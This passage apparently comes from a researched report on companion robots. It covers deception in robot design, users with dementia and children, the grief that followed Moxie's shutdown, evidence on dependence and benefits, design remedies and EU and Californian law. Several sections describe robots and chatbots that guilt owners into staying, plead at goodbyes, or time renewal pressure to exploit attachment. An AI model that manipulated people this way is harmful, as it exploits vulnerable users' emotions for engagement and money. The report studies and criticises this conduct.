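Babel and colleagues think level 1 should be standard for most products. They would allow level 2 only for a strong reason, such as better learning or health, and level 3 only in rare cases, such as talking to someone who is about to attempt suicide. A single sentence can change a machine's level. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" goes from level 0 to level 3, but goes down to level 1 if it adds that it was joking and can't really love anything.

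In one experiment, the robot Nao tried to influence people's guesses about the number of jelly beans in a jar. It told some people that its computer vision system had counted them, and others that it would be happy if they used its guess. The emotional appeal influenced people significantly more. Nao is plainly a robot, so this is some evidence that an emotional claim can work on people who can see that a machine is making it.

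The scale doesn't suit companion robots well. Babel and colleagues say that even a robot that can't speak presents itself as humanlike if its movements communicate emotions. By that standard, most companion robots probably belong at level 3, since their purpose is to seem fond of their owners. A contented purr and a plea to renew a subscription could then get the same rating, because the scale measures how much a robot pretends rather than what it gets people to do. Level 1 may not suit these robots either. The paper cites doubts about whether a robot that admits it is only a machine can be an effective companion.

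Babel and colleagues' proposal for obtaining consent is more useful. The maker would arrange a conversation with the owner before she uses the robot, with example scenarios, rather than hiding the details in a user agreement. It would cover who has an interest in the robot, what the robot is meant to achieve, which methods it may use and what could go wrong. The owner could then learn why the robot droops its eyes. But Babel and colleagues suggest that the robot itself could hold this conversation, which seems unwise, because its charm might influence her answer. They describe their framework as a preliminary draft and say it needs empirical research.

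### When the owner has dementia

A person with dementia may not know that a robot is a machine, or may know it only on some days. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 26 studies in which a total of 558 people with dementia interacted with physical robots.

Wang and colleagues identified three groups of cues that might mislead people. Some robots show signs of life, such as a heartbeat, blinking or a slight sway that looks like breathing. Others seem to have social intentions, like a robot cat that rolls onto its back to invite play. Many also resemble familiar beings, with a cat's meow or a baby's cry. Hard plastic and clumsy movements may instead remind people that the robot is artificial. They suspect that several lifelike cues together are more misleading than any one of them. But the studies can't show which cues cause false beliefs.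 That would take experiments that deliberately vary the cues.

Some participants seemed to think the robots were alive. When a baby robot called Hiro began to cry, a woman with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy. Another participant worried about being unable to breastfeed it. People asked about feeding a robot cat and letting it out.

Other remarks are harder to interpret. Someone who felt sorry for a robot cat with "two broken legs" added, "Good job it's not real!" A hospital patient told Paro that he loved it, but also mentioned its batteries. One participant saw a robot cat as a machine on some days and as a real cat on others.

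People without dementia are also kind to robots, so such kindness doesn't prove that someone believes the robot is alive. The main question for Wang and colleagues is whether the person is knowingly playing along. They think deception becomes a problem when slower reasoning never corrects someone's quick impression that the robot is alive, which may happen more often in people with dementia. This is difficult to detect because most of the evidence comes from carers' and researchers' reports of what participants seemed to think.

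Staff can also create the illusion that a robot is alive. Thirteen of the studies reported how staff or other helpers talked about the robot during sessions. In eight, they explained what it was or spoke about it neutrally, and in five they encouraged the idea that it was alive, with some studies including both approaches. One helper told a patient that Paro seemed to like him. A robot called Sanne was introduced as a floor cleaner on seven occasions and as a cat on six.

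There is a good case for sometimes putting comfort before accuracy. Wang and colleagues describe a man whose wife, who had dementia, became upset whenever he said goodbye. He began telling her he was going shopping, which reassured her that he would soon be back. Technology and Society contrasts Kant's view that lying is fundamentally wrong with the consequentialist view that results can justify deception, including in dementia care. Repeating the truth does little good for someone who would forget it within an hour and be upset each time she heard it.

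But the illusion can also cause distress. Some people thought a robot cat was meowing because it needed something, and became upset when they couldn't help. Wang and colleagues think it may be right to use a robot despite the deception if the therapeutic benefits far outweigh the ethical risks, though they ask who should decide. They suggest that carers can go along with a person's mistaken belief but shouldn't encourage it. This seems a sensible compromise. A carer doesn't have to contradict a woman who thinks the baby robot is hungry, but saying it is hungry to someone who hadn't thought so could give them a new worry.

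### What children believe

Parents usually agree to a robot on their child's behalf, but the child may not understand it even if they do. According to research that Berzuk and colleagues cite, children regard robots as social beings and even as friends. This doesn't quite show that children think robots have feelings, since a child can call a teddy bear a friend without thinking it can be hurt.

Children may not see robots as simply alive or not alive. Berzuk and colleagues also cite the hypothesis that people place robots in a new category, between living things and objects, and credit them with thoughts and intentions. A child who saw a robot this way could correctly say "It's a robot" and still worry about leaving it alone. The experiment with the button on Zeno's chest showed that what children see also affects their beliefs.

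Berzuk and colleagues discuss a case study of an autistic boy who spent about 15 minutes with the robot Nao. He showed fewer autistic behaviours than in class, but the researchers who ran the session warned that children could become permanently attached to the robot or prefer it to people. Parents who hope a robot will help their child may feel they have to accept whatever terms the company offers. Explaining to parents how the robot works might give them a more accurate picture of it but do little for the child.

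In 2002 Sparrow considered My Real Baby, an interactive doll with 15 "emotional states", and thought it raised no new ethical issues compared with an ordinary doll, although he wanted to know more about its effects on children. That is harder to say about Miko 3, because a company is responsible for what it says, whereas children decide what their ordinary dolls say. Miko 3 told a tester that it would be very sad if they left.

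Babel and colleagues describe a problem they call "Santa Claus AI". A reading robot that says "I learn so much when you read to me!" might help a child learn, but somebody eventually has to explain that it isn't a person. Parents can usually choose when to tell a child the truth about Santa Claus, but a company may force the conversation about the robot on them by shutting the robot down, which can leave the child grieving.

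### What 67 exhibition visitors thought

Potential buyers may be less worried about deception than philosophers are. Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, surveyed 67 exhibition visitors after they had tried four robot animals, including Paro and a Joy for All cat. The visitors' average age was 28. Most had older relatives, and 11 had a relative with dementia.

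When asked an open question about ethical concerns, 40 of the 67 people said they had none and 20 had some. The most common concern, mentioned by seven people, was that robots would reduce human contact. Only four (6%) mentioned deception.

The visitors then rated a list of possible problems from 1 (not at all a concern) to 7 (very much a concern). Unequal access for people with less money averaged highest, at 4.72, followed by the use of robots for carers' convenience at 3.98, deception at 3.44, reduced human contact at 3.06 and privacy at 2.17. Only unequal access scored above the scale's midpoint, which is 4, not 3.5 as Bradwell and colleagues treat it. Reduced human contact was one of the lowest-rated problems on the list, although it was the most common worry when people answered in their own words.

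The survey suggests that ethical worries mostly wouldn't stop younger relatives from buying a robot, since 39 of the 67 said they would buy one and nobody gave an ethical concern as a reason not to. It can't establish whether the robots deceive people, or whether that would be wrong. The visitors had also chosen to attend an exhibition about technology and human connection, and the animals they tried couldn't talk, so their answers are weak evidence about a robot that pleads with its owner.

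Relatives cannot necessarily speak for the people who would live with the robots. Bradwell and colleagues cite an earlier study in which informal carers were less sensitive to privacy concerns than older people with cognitive impairments were. In their own survey, one reason visitors gave for not buying a robot for an older relative was "They can decide themselves".

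## What harms have owners suffered, and what good have the robots done?

Grief when a robot stops working is the best-documented harm to companion robots' owners. The evidence on dependence and withdrawal from other people comes mainly from chatbot users, and ruinous spending on a beloved robot is still mostly a prediction. The table sorts these harms by where people have observed them. Loss of privacy also belongs in the top group, because strangers could download what Miko 3 had said to children.

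| Harm | Robot owners | Chatbot users | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grief at a shutdown | Families' videos and posts | Reported by Replika users | Documented in robot owners |
| Distress in everyday use | Some people with dementia; a few children | Reported in interviews | Documented in robot owners |
| Dependence | Unclear | Linked to heavy use | Documented only in chatbot users |
| Withdrawal from people | Some studies suggest the opposite | Found in a trial, for some users | Documented only in chatbot users |
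| Spending under emotional pressure | Offers to pay more | Individual accounts | Mostly argued |

### How Moxie ended

Moxie was a 15-inch robot with an animated face, made for children aged 5 to 10. Embodied released it in 2020 and promised customers on its website "a compassionate pal" for their children. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters*, the robot cost $799 and began with a series of "missions" in which it and the child got to know each other. After that it could tell jokes, play games and chat about the child's interests and feelings, but only while connected to a remote AI system that Embodied paid for.

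In December 2024 Embodied told customers that it was closing. Its *Closing FAQs* explained that a lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute and that Moxie robots would probably stop working within days. The company would not give refunds, but if it sold its assets it would try to give priority to people who had bought a Moxie in the past 30 days. Families paying in instalments had to contact their lender about the payments. The terms of service allowed Embodied to end the service without notice, and the company described the warning as a courtesy. It also supplied a letter to help parents tell their children.

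A few months earlier, when Amazon ended service for Astro, a wheeled robot that patrolled with a camera, it promised customers a refund of the $2,349.99 price and a $300 credit, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*. Amazon could afford this, but Embodied had run out of money. A small company's promise of refunds is therefore worth little unless it has set the money aside.

Many families filmed their goodbyes. CCCB Lab's *Technogrief* describes one video in which a father tells his crying daughter that the company ran out of money, that somebody might buy it, and that she should play with Moxie as much as she can. An owner named Heather asked her robot whether she should keep it on a shelf once it had been turned off. Moxie said yes, because "that way we can keep chatting", although it would no longer be able to talk. It is unclear whether Embodied had prepared the robot for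 such questions or the language model produced something comforting on its own.

Other parents were angry. "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed," one wrote in a post that Longreads quotes. Another hoped Embodied would give families a couple of days to say goodbye.

Others tried to save the robot. Embodied's chief executive, Paolo Pirjanian, said some parents had offered to pay subscription fees "far above" anything the company had considered, and others had suggested buying it outright, according to Popular Science.

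### A rescue that many families couldn't use

Embodied said in its closing notice that Moxie's cloud services could not be replicated locally. Within weeks, the company released software that replicated much of what they did. *Moxie Christmas Miracle*, a thread on a hobbyists' forum, gives the planned release date as January 17, 2025. In *OpenMoxie Release*, Embodied told families they could now run the robot from their own homes and that the company's servers would shut down by January 30.

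To use OpenMoxie, a family first had to install an update on the robot, which could take an hour, and then set up the new software themselves. Embodied had no support staff left, so it sent people to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video for help. It offered the software "as is", without promising that it would be secure or even work. Six Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* points out that many owners may have missed the update or been unable to finish the setup. A family that had already said goodbye to Moxie and put it in a cupboard could easily have missed the update.

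*Rip Moxie* (Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues, 2026), a study presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, analysed Embodied's public statements and users' online reactions. It found that the company missed chances to prepare families for their last interactions with the robot. Robot makers often design an owner's first days with a robot carefully to build a bond, but give much less attention to the last ones. With no planned ending, parents had to handle the technical problems, the explanations and their children's feelings.

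Sara Harrison's August 2026 report for MIT Technology Review, as summarised by Longreads, found some promise in using robots as therapy for autistic and other neurodivergent children. Research suggests that the robots can help children practise social skills, and they are patient when therapists and parents are exhausted. The children who may gain most from a robot like Moxie may therefore also be badly hurt when it stops working.

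No one knows how many children were badly hurt. For *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok, YouTube and Instagram and found 11 different videos directly about the shutdown, though Moxie had reached tens of thousands of American families. Parents probably filmed the strongest reactions, and many who grieved would not have posted anything. The videos show that some children were very upset that week, but not how they felt by the summer.

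Yang and colleagues showed four of the clips to 72 American adults and asked who was responsible. Participants most often named the company, but many also blamed parents for allowing the attachment. They were almost evenly split on whether the service should have to continue. The participants were strangers watching a video, so their answers are evidence of public opinion, not of what the families went through.

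### Aibo's slower ending

Sony's first Aibo robot dogs lasted much longer. Sony stopped making them in 2006, after selling about 150,000, according to NHPR, a public radio station in New Hampshire. Sony kept a repair "clinic" open until spare parts ran out, which had happened by 2014, according to *Japan's Robots*. National Geographic's *In Japan, a Buddhist Funeral Service for Robot Dogs* reports that some owners took the end of support to mean their dogs would die, and began sharing tips on looking after them.

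Owners could also take their robot dogs to A-Fun, a repair company founded by Norimatsu Nobuyuki, a former Sony employee. It kept many of the dogs running with parts from others that were beyond repair. In 2018 a temple held a funeral for 114 of the dogs.

Old Aibos didn't depend on a server, so they failed at different times, and a skilled repairer could often fix them. Their owners had years to get used to the idea of losing them. Moxies did depend on a server, and all those that hadn't moved to OpenMoxie stopped working at about the same time, within two months of the announcement. Repairing the hardware couldn't bring them back.

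The current Aibo, launched in 2018, uses Sony's cloud service, so its owners are more exposed. In June 2026 Sony announced that it would stop selling the robot in Japan once stocks ran out but would continue to supply parts and repairs, according to The Straits Times' *Sony to end sales of robot pet dog Aibo in Japan* (2026). By November the dogs had sold out and Sony had stopped making them, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Sony's dog robot offers companionship* (2026).

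Since 2023, Sony has taken back aibo robot dogs whose owners can no longer keep them and passed them to hospitals and care organisations, according to IT之家's *索尼宣布AI机器狗aibo ERS-1000将在日本停售* (2026). An owner who moves into a nursing home may find returning the dog easier than throwing it away.

### Why a cultivated bond makes the ending worse

Losing a Moxie meant losing more than money, because its value lay partly in what it had learned about one particular child. Another Moxie would not have fully replaced it. According to Axios, Moxie's ability to ask questions and get to know its owner attracted buyers and then added to the sense of loss.

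When Moxie's servers shut down, a child who is used to the robot answering may feel that a friend has died or is refusing to talk. Advertising can add to the shock. Yang and colleagues quote a promise typical of children's companion robots, "always patient, always present", which a company that depends on its next funding round can't be sure of keeping.

Uncertainty probably made the loss worse. Embodied kept looking for a new "home" for Moxie, so parents couldn't say for certain whether the robot was gone for good. Psychologists call a loss without a clear ending "ambiguous loss", and it can be hard to grieve because whoever is gone might come back.

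People also mourn machines that weren't designed for companionship. *Death of a Robot* (Carter, Reig and colleagues, 2020) analysed social media posts about robots that had stopped operating, including the Mars rover Opportunity. Most tweets about the rover called it "you", "he" or "she", although people used "R.I.P." almost entirely for humans and animals. Unlike the loss of a child's companion robot, however, the rover's end didn't leave parents having to explain to a young child why it wouldn't play any more.

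Several of Yang and colleagues' participants replied that loss is part of life, and one compared Moxie to a pet. That's a fair point, since a child's grief for a dog doesn't show that the family was wrong to get one. But a breeder doesn't control when a dog dies. Embodied encouraged the attachment, knew its finances better than any parent did, and could have prepared in advance a version of the robot that worked without its servers.

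### Dependence, and the problem of who seeks a companion

People can be attached to a companion without being dependent on it. Dependence means struggling to cope without the companion or being unable to cut down. Yang and colleagues cite a four-year study of 19 families with a reading robot. Eighteen of the families kept the robot after their children had outgrown it, charged it and gave it a place in the home. This looks more like keeping a favourite teddy bear than dependence.

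The best evidence on dependence comes from research on chatbots. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and less socialising. But participants chose how much time to spend, so the trial can't show that the extra time caused any of this.

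*Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* (Uğuz, 2026) describes a Stanford study that linked intense chatbot use among people with few social ties to greater loneliness and lower wellbeing. Uğuz says that the use increases loneliness, but the link could also arise because lonely people have more reason to use a companion heavily.

Comparing heavy and light users can make a companion robot look harmful even if it has no effect or helps. Suppose that 100 of 200 people are lonely, and that 60 of the lonely people and 20 of the others become heavy users. If the robot has no effect on anyone, 75% of the 80 heavy users are lonely, compared with 33% of the 120 light users. If it instead helps 15 of the lonely heavy users stop being lonely, 56% of heavy users are still lonely, compared with the same 33% of light users.

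Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives a companion, or by following people from before they get one. It is unclear whether anyone has used either method to measure dependence in people who bought a robot.

 

### Withdrawal from other people

Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial which found that, for some groups, a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. Because the trial assigned the companion at random, it is better evidence of cause than a survey. However, Chen and Hiniker don't give the size of the effect, and the companions were chatbots rather than robots.

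Studies have found that robots in shared spaces can encourage people to socialize with each other. Prescott and Robillard describe a community of older adults where robots drew residents into the common area and gave them something to talk about. Paro has also encouraged people with dementia to interact in groups.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. A robot in a shared lounge is a novelty that neighbours can talk about with each other. An owner who lives alone has nobody at home to discuss the robot with, and may feel less need to go out. Relatives may also call less often once they know the owner has company, which could leave the owner more isolated even if he or she hasn't withdrawn from anyone.

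### Distress and guilt in everyday use

Robots can upset people even when they work as intended. Some people with dementia became distressed when they couldn't soothe a meowing robot cat, and a reviewer's daughter cried when KATA Friends went to sleep at the end of its trial. These are individual observations, so they don't show how common such distress is. The experiments on guilt towards robots used short sessions or videos and did not follow owners over time.

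The most serious reports concern chatbots. Uğuz notes that children, people with cognitive impairments and people in poor mental health have reportedly been harmed by emotional conversations with them. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is reading court documents from such cases to learn how harmless exchanges turned into dangerous attachments. The team also plans to simulate conversations between chatbots and artificial users.

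Court documents can show how a relationship changed over months, which a laboratory session can't. But they contain allegations, and people sue over the worst outcomes, so the documents don't show what usually happens. We can only guess whether a robot's body would make such conversations more dangerous.

### Spending under emotional pressure

Parents offered Embodied much higher fees just after learning that they would lose their robots. These offers are the closest thing to evidence that attachment to a robot raises what people will pay, but the parents may have had other reasons. They had spent $799 on a robot that was about to become useless, and some valued it as therapy. We know about the offers only from the chief executive, and no parent seems to have paid.

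Common Sense Media rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" after testing Miko 3 and two other toys. Its warning that attachment keeps customers paying is reasonable given how the products work, but it doesn't show how much families spent because a child was attached.

Uğuz adds that the harm may fall mainly on vulnerable people. If a company earns more from users who form intense attachments, lonely, bereaved or ill users will be its most profitable customers, even if it doesn't target them. Uğuz compares this to indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral hurts one group more than others.

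A maker could test the idea by using its own records to check whether owners who interact most affectionately with their robots accept price rises more often than equally wealthy owners who are less affectionate. Even then, some would be paying more because they got more out of the robot, which is a normal reason to pay more. The maker would also have to ask owners whether they later regretted paying, since those are the worrying cases.

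### What the trials show about benefits

The evidence for benefits includes randomised trials, which avoid the bias that arises when lonely people choose companions for themselves. A trial led by Wendy Moyle and published in 2017 tested Paro, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. It randomly assigned each home to Paro, Paro with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. Residents in the first two groups spent 15 minutes with the seal three times a week for ten weeks.

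In video recordings, residents with a working Paro were less agitated and showed more pleasure than those who had usual care. But the working seal did better than the switched-off one only at engaging residents, who looked at it and talked to it more. The three groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. Much of the comfort may therefore come from holding something soft, which a toy can provide without sensors, a subscription or emotional tactics.

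Loneliness has also fallen in small trials. In New Zealand, Hayley Robinson and colleagues followed 40 care-home residents for 12 weeks and found that those who had sessions with Paro became less lonely than those who did other activities. Prescott and Robillard describe a care-home study in which visits from Sony's Aibo reduced loneliness about as much as visits from a real dog. In such studies, a person brought the robot or dog to the residents, and that person's regular visits may explain part of the improvement.

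Children may respond more to a working robot than to a soft toy. In a pilot trial with 54 children that Prescott and Robillard describe, those who played with a robot bear were more joyful and agreeable than those who had a plush bear or a tablet version of the robot. But a person operated the bear remotely, so the children were partly responding to the operator's wit and timing. The three groups, of about 18 children each, were also too small to show much about the size of the difference.

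Reviews that combine many studies are less encouraging than the individual results. Prescott and Robillard cite a review of 95 studies on social robots and older people. Most of the studies reported that the robots could improve positive emotions, but only nine reported an effect on relationships, and two of those found less loneliness. A narrower review of randomised trials found improvements in agitation, anxiety, loneliness and the use of medication, but when its researchers pooled the results, they found no robust effect. Both reviews called for more rigorous research.

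A companion robot can probably calm or cheer some people for a while, particularly in a care home where staff run the sessions, and that benefit is worthwhile. But we can't infer from this what a talking robot does for someone who buys one and lives alone with it for years.

### The case that these relationships are good for people

Prescott and Robillard think critics hold robots to an ideal that human relationships don't meet either. Aristotle distinguished friends who are useful, friends who are pleasant and "virtue" friends, who admire each other and share values. Many philosophers say a robot could be a useful or pleasant friend but never a virtue friend. Prescott and Robillard reply that people value many unequal human relationships too.

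They also want critics to compare robots with the care people actually get. Some fear that robot carers would rob older people of their dignity, but human carers sometimes mistreat the people they look after. Anyone who predicts that robots will replace human contact, they argue, has to explain step by step how that would happen, instead of assuming that families and care homes will overuse them. They think there is a good initial case for finding out whether a robot helps someone who is already isolated.

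This is a persuasive case for running trials but a weaker defence of the products on sale, because Prescott and Robillard say less about who controls the robot and what that company wants. Their own classification of relationships also suggests caution, since they consider a brief, task-focused exchange with a customer-service robot less risky than a relationship that is intense, emotional or tilted in the robot's favour. Makers of companion robots aim for intensity and emotion, and a maker that can withdraw the robot unless its owner pays is in the stronger position.

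### Does the same attachment do both?

Some benefits don't seem to need much attachment. A care-home resident who strokes Paro for 15 minutes may be calmer afterwards even if she has forgotten it by dinner, and ending the session causes no grief. A child who confides in Moxie every night gets a different benefit, which depends on what the robot has learned about her and on her wanting to talk to it, and for the same reasons she cries when it stops working.

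The extra influence a robot gets from being in the room can probably also benefit or harm its owner. It should help the robot coax her through her exercises, but also into renewing a subscription.

If attachment increases both the monthly benefit and the grief at the end, a family's overall gain depends heavily on how long the robot lasts, because the benefit adds up every month while the grief comes once. A child who got a Moxie in 2020 had about four years of company to set against the loss. A child who got one for Christmas in 2024 had only a few weeks, which may have been just long enough to become fond of it.

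None of the robot trials described here set out to measure both benefit and harm in the same people. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial came closer by tracking loneliness and dependence together, but it used a chatbot and lasted only four weeks. A robot study could measure both by recording owners' loneliness, contact with other people and spending for a year, then taking the robot away for two weeks, with their agreement, to see who missed it and how badly. If the owners who had gained most also suffered most, makers could not simply remove the harm and keep the benefit. If they were different people, a doctor or relative might learn to predict who should have a robot and who would be better off with a soft toy.

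## What could designers and lawmakers require?

If the same attachment brings both comfort and grief, a maker can't prevent the grief through design, but it can stop using the attachment against the owner. A robot that learns from its owner repeats a loop of sensing, inferring, acting, measuring and adjusting. Most of the remedies below change one step in that loop, and the last deals with what happens when the loop stops.

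| Remedy | What it changes | Cost to the maker | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don't reward time spent | How the robot adjusts | A free measurement, and some engagement | Indirect, from chatbots |
| Keep emotion data out of sales | What the maker does with an inference | Sales made at weak moments | Unclear whether anyone has tried it |
| Process signals on the device | Where sensor data goes | Better chips, less training data | On sale, but untested against manipulation |
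| Let the owner leave | How the robot acts at a goodbye | Seconds or minutes of use | Tested in a chatbot |
| Plan for the end of service | What follows a shutdown | Money and staff time set aside | Proposals from one shutdown |

### Taking time out of the reward

In the invented example of three farewells, a maker that rewarded both minutes and owners' ratings still got a manipulative robot unless it gave the ratings enough weight. A simpler rule, which requires no choice of weight, is to give no reward for extra minutes once the owner starts to leave. The plain farewell then scores 8 points, the hint 6 and the plea 3, so the robot uses the plain farewell.

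The ratings can still mislead if some owners don't answer. Suppose a quarter of owners enjoy being begged to stay and rate the plea 9, while the rest rate it 1. The average across all owners is 3. But if only the owners who enjoy it answer, and the software counts only their ratings, the plea scores 9 and beats the plain farewell. The maker therefore has to check which owners aren't answering.

The rule also has to apply to staff who choose between software versions, or they will simply pick the ones that increase the time owners spend with the robot. Makers will probably resist this more than the change to the algorithm, because investors ask about engagement. The closest evidence that a company can manage without pressuring users to stay is Flourish, the wellness app that produced no manipulative farewells in the audit of companion chatbots. But we can't tell from the audit which design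 choice was responsible or what the company gave up by making it.

### Keeping feelings out of sales

Engineers could split the robot's software in two. The part that comforts the owner could use data about her mood, while the part that sells things would have access only to the date and her subscription. Every owner would get the same renewal notice by email 30 days before the plan ended, and the robot would never mention the renewal.

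An auditor with access to the logs could check whether mood data is kept separate from sales. If offers reached owners on bad evenings more often than chance would predict, mood data would be influencing sales. The maker would also have to exclude renewals from the reward used to train the robot's everyday behaviour. Otherwise the robot could spend eleven months learning whatever makes owners renew, and a neutral email in the twelfth would change little. This concern is plausible, since Berzuk and colleagues cite research linking one-sided bonds to impulse buying.

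A maker would need both this separation and on-device processing, because a robot that processes signals on the device could still use its own private records to time a plea.

### Letting the owner leave

Chen and Hiniker make three recommendations for companion chatbots, based on their interviews. A companion should accept the end of a relationship gracefully. It should match the user's level of intimacy instead of always raising it. It should also follow models of healthy relationships, in which people don't end every remark with a question to keep the other person talking. They haven't tested these proposals.

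A robot that matches its owner's level of intimacy protects owners who want to keep some distance, but if an owner grows steadily more attached, the robot will keep becoming more intimate too.

In the experiment with the chatbot Jessie, the plea kept people on the app for less than half a minute longer and put them off it, so a maker might do better without it. The hint about "one more thing" kept people longer without putting them off, so a maker has little commercial reason to drop it. A regulator would probably have to require makers to remove such hints.

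### Sullins's three rules

Sullins proposed three rules for designers in 2012:

1. A robot may act in predictably human ways, but designers shouldn't use this to fool people into thinking it feels more than it does.
2. Designers should aim for friendship before romance, since friendship will be hard enough to achieve.
3. Designers shouldn't build robots that intentionally lie to people and use those lies to manipulate what they do.

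The third rule is the most useful because it prohibits only behaviour that involves both a lie and an attempt to steer someone. It allows a robot to purr, since purring only encourages the owner to keep stroking it. It prohibits a robot from trying to get its owner to pay by saying it is frightened of being switched off.

The rule has two gaps, though. First, it doesn't cover threats that the maker has made true. If the company makes a robot stop moving when it has no paid plan, then "I'll go to sleep on Friday" is accurate, however much it upsets a child. Second, a robot that has learned to plead was not intentionally built to lie. It would be more natural to hold the maker responsible for any lie that reasonable testing would have revealed.

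The second rule would take away much of the market for romantic humanoids, but it would not have helped the children who lost Moxie, because Embodied sold that robot as a friend. Sullins defends all three rules with philosophical arguments and does not report testing them.

### Planning for the last day

Robot makers could plan the end of a robot's service as carefully as its first week. After studying the Moxie shutdown, Cagiltay and colleagues made recommendations for what they call "ethical sunsetting". They also redesigned "offboarding", the process of ending a product's use, to help owners detach in a healthy way. Studying one shutdown can help identify what went wrong, but it can't show that the new process would comfort a child.

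Advance notice and a proper goodbye cost little, but keeping the servers running costs more. If the servers cost $3 a month for each robot, an invented figure, six months of service after a closure would cost $18 per robot, about 2% of Moxie's $799 price. For 10,000 robots, the total would be $180,000. The harder part for a start-up is that it has to keep this money in an account its creditors can't reach, when it could be spending it on salaries.

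Before getting into trouble, a maker could also write software that runs without the company's servers and leave a copy with a third party. Embodied's late release of OpenMoxie shows that this is feasible.

Designers also need to plan for updates that remove features or change a robot's personality. Berzuk and colleagues describe how the chatbot Replika lost its ability to hold erotic conversations in 2023. Users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention, and it later restored the feature for people whose "relationships" predated the change. A robot maker could likewise let existing owners keep the old personality after an update, though it would have to maintain two versions.

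### What the EU bans

Makers could adopt any of these remedies voluntarily, but those that do may lose money to competitors that don't. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt to set common rules. Article 5, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the July 2026 amendments, contains two relevant bans.

The ban on manipulation applies only if four things are true:

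- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to that person, someone else or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability covers AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. The system must also materially distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. Loneliness is not a listed vulnerability, so a lonely 35-year-old would have to argue that it is a "social situation", although a lonely 85-year-old might qualify because of age.

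Both bans cover physical robots that use AI. They can also apply to behaviour that nobody planned, because they cover a system's effects as well as its purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* confirms that the manipulation ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, but the ban doesn't require it, so a maker couldn't escape the ban just by showing that its robot had learned clingy behaviour on its own.

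Most engagement optimisation falls below the harm threshold, so the prohibition doesn't cover it. Ten extra minutes with a robot at bedtime is hardly significant harm, even if the robot got them by making its owner feel guilty. A regulator would probably need evidence of something worse, such as lost savings or a mental-health crisis, and would have to link it to the robot. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment.

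The bans have applied since February 2025, but about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) considered whether to extend the list. The Commission thought the bans already covered the most harmful dark patterns and addictive designs, and decided to monitor AI companions and collect more evidence. The main additions to the list that summer, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dealt with AI-generated sexual images.

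### Reading emotions at home

The EU's ban on inferring emotions applies only in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A school therefore can't use a mood-reading robot tutor for ordinary teaching, but a family can use the same robot with a child at home.

Outside those places, the AI Act treats emotion recognition as "high-risk". A maker will have to manage the risks, keep records and show that its system meets the Act's requirements. These duties would shift much of the burden of proof onto makers, but the 2026 amendments postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Act also defines emotion narrowly. Its recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a maker could say that its robot detects only tiredness.

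A separate duty to tell people about emotion recognition already applies. The European Commission's *Article 50*, the official text of the Act's transparency rules, places this duty on the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system. A care home would have to tell residents and visitors that a robot was reading their emotions. People who use AI privately don't count as deployers, so an owner at home wouldn't have to tell her guests. The maker would have the duty only if it also counted as a deployer.

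### What a robot must disclose

Since August 2026, makers have had to ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list robotic companion pets among the products covered.

A maker that gives no notice has to show that none was needed. This is easier if the robot has visible mechanical parts than if it closely resembles a real animal. The Commission would accept the argument only when there is almost no doubt, and not when children, older people or people with cognitive disabilities are likely users and might be confused. It gives a highly realistic robot pet as an example that wouldn't qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, but under them most makers of companion robots would find it hard to justify giving no notice.

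The Commission expects a clear notice by the first interaction, and a line in the terms and conditions isn't enough. Where people may form emotional attachments, it thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary, and a robot must also say what it is when asked. Makers can choose the method, such as a spoken sentence or a visible label.

The duty covers what the robot is but not what its behavior is meant to achieve, so a robot could still droop its eyes to keep its owner at home.

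### California, China and US federal law

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers AI systems that have a natural-language interface and can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship. It exempts smart speakers only if they neither sustain relationships nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The law therefore seems to cover a companion robot that talks, but not one that only purrs and moves around.

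The law requires operators to say that the companion is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards delivered at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, but legislators removed that restriction. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation but must prove both the violation and the injury.

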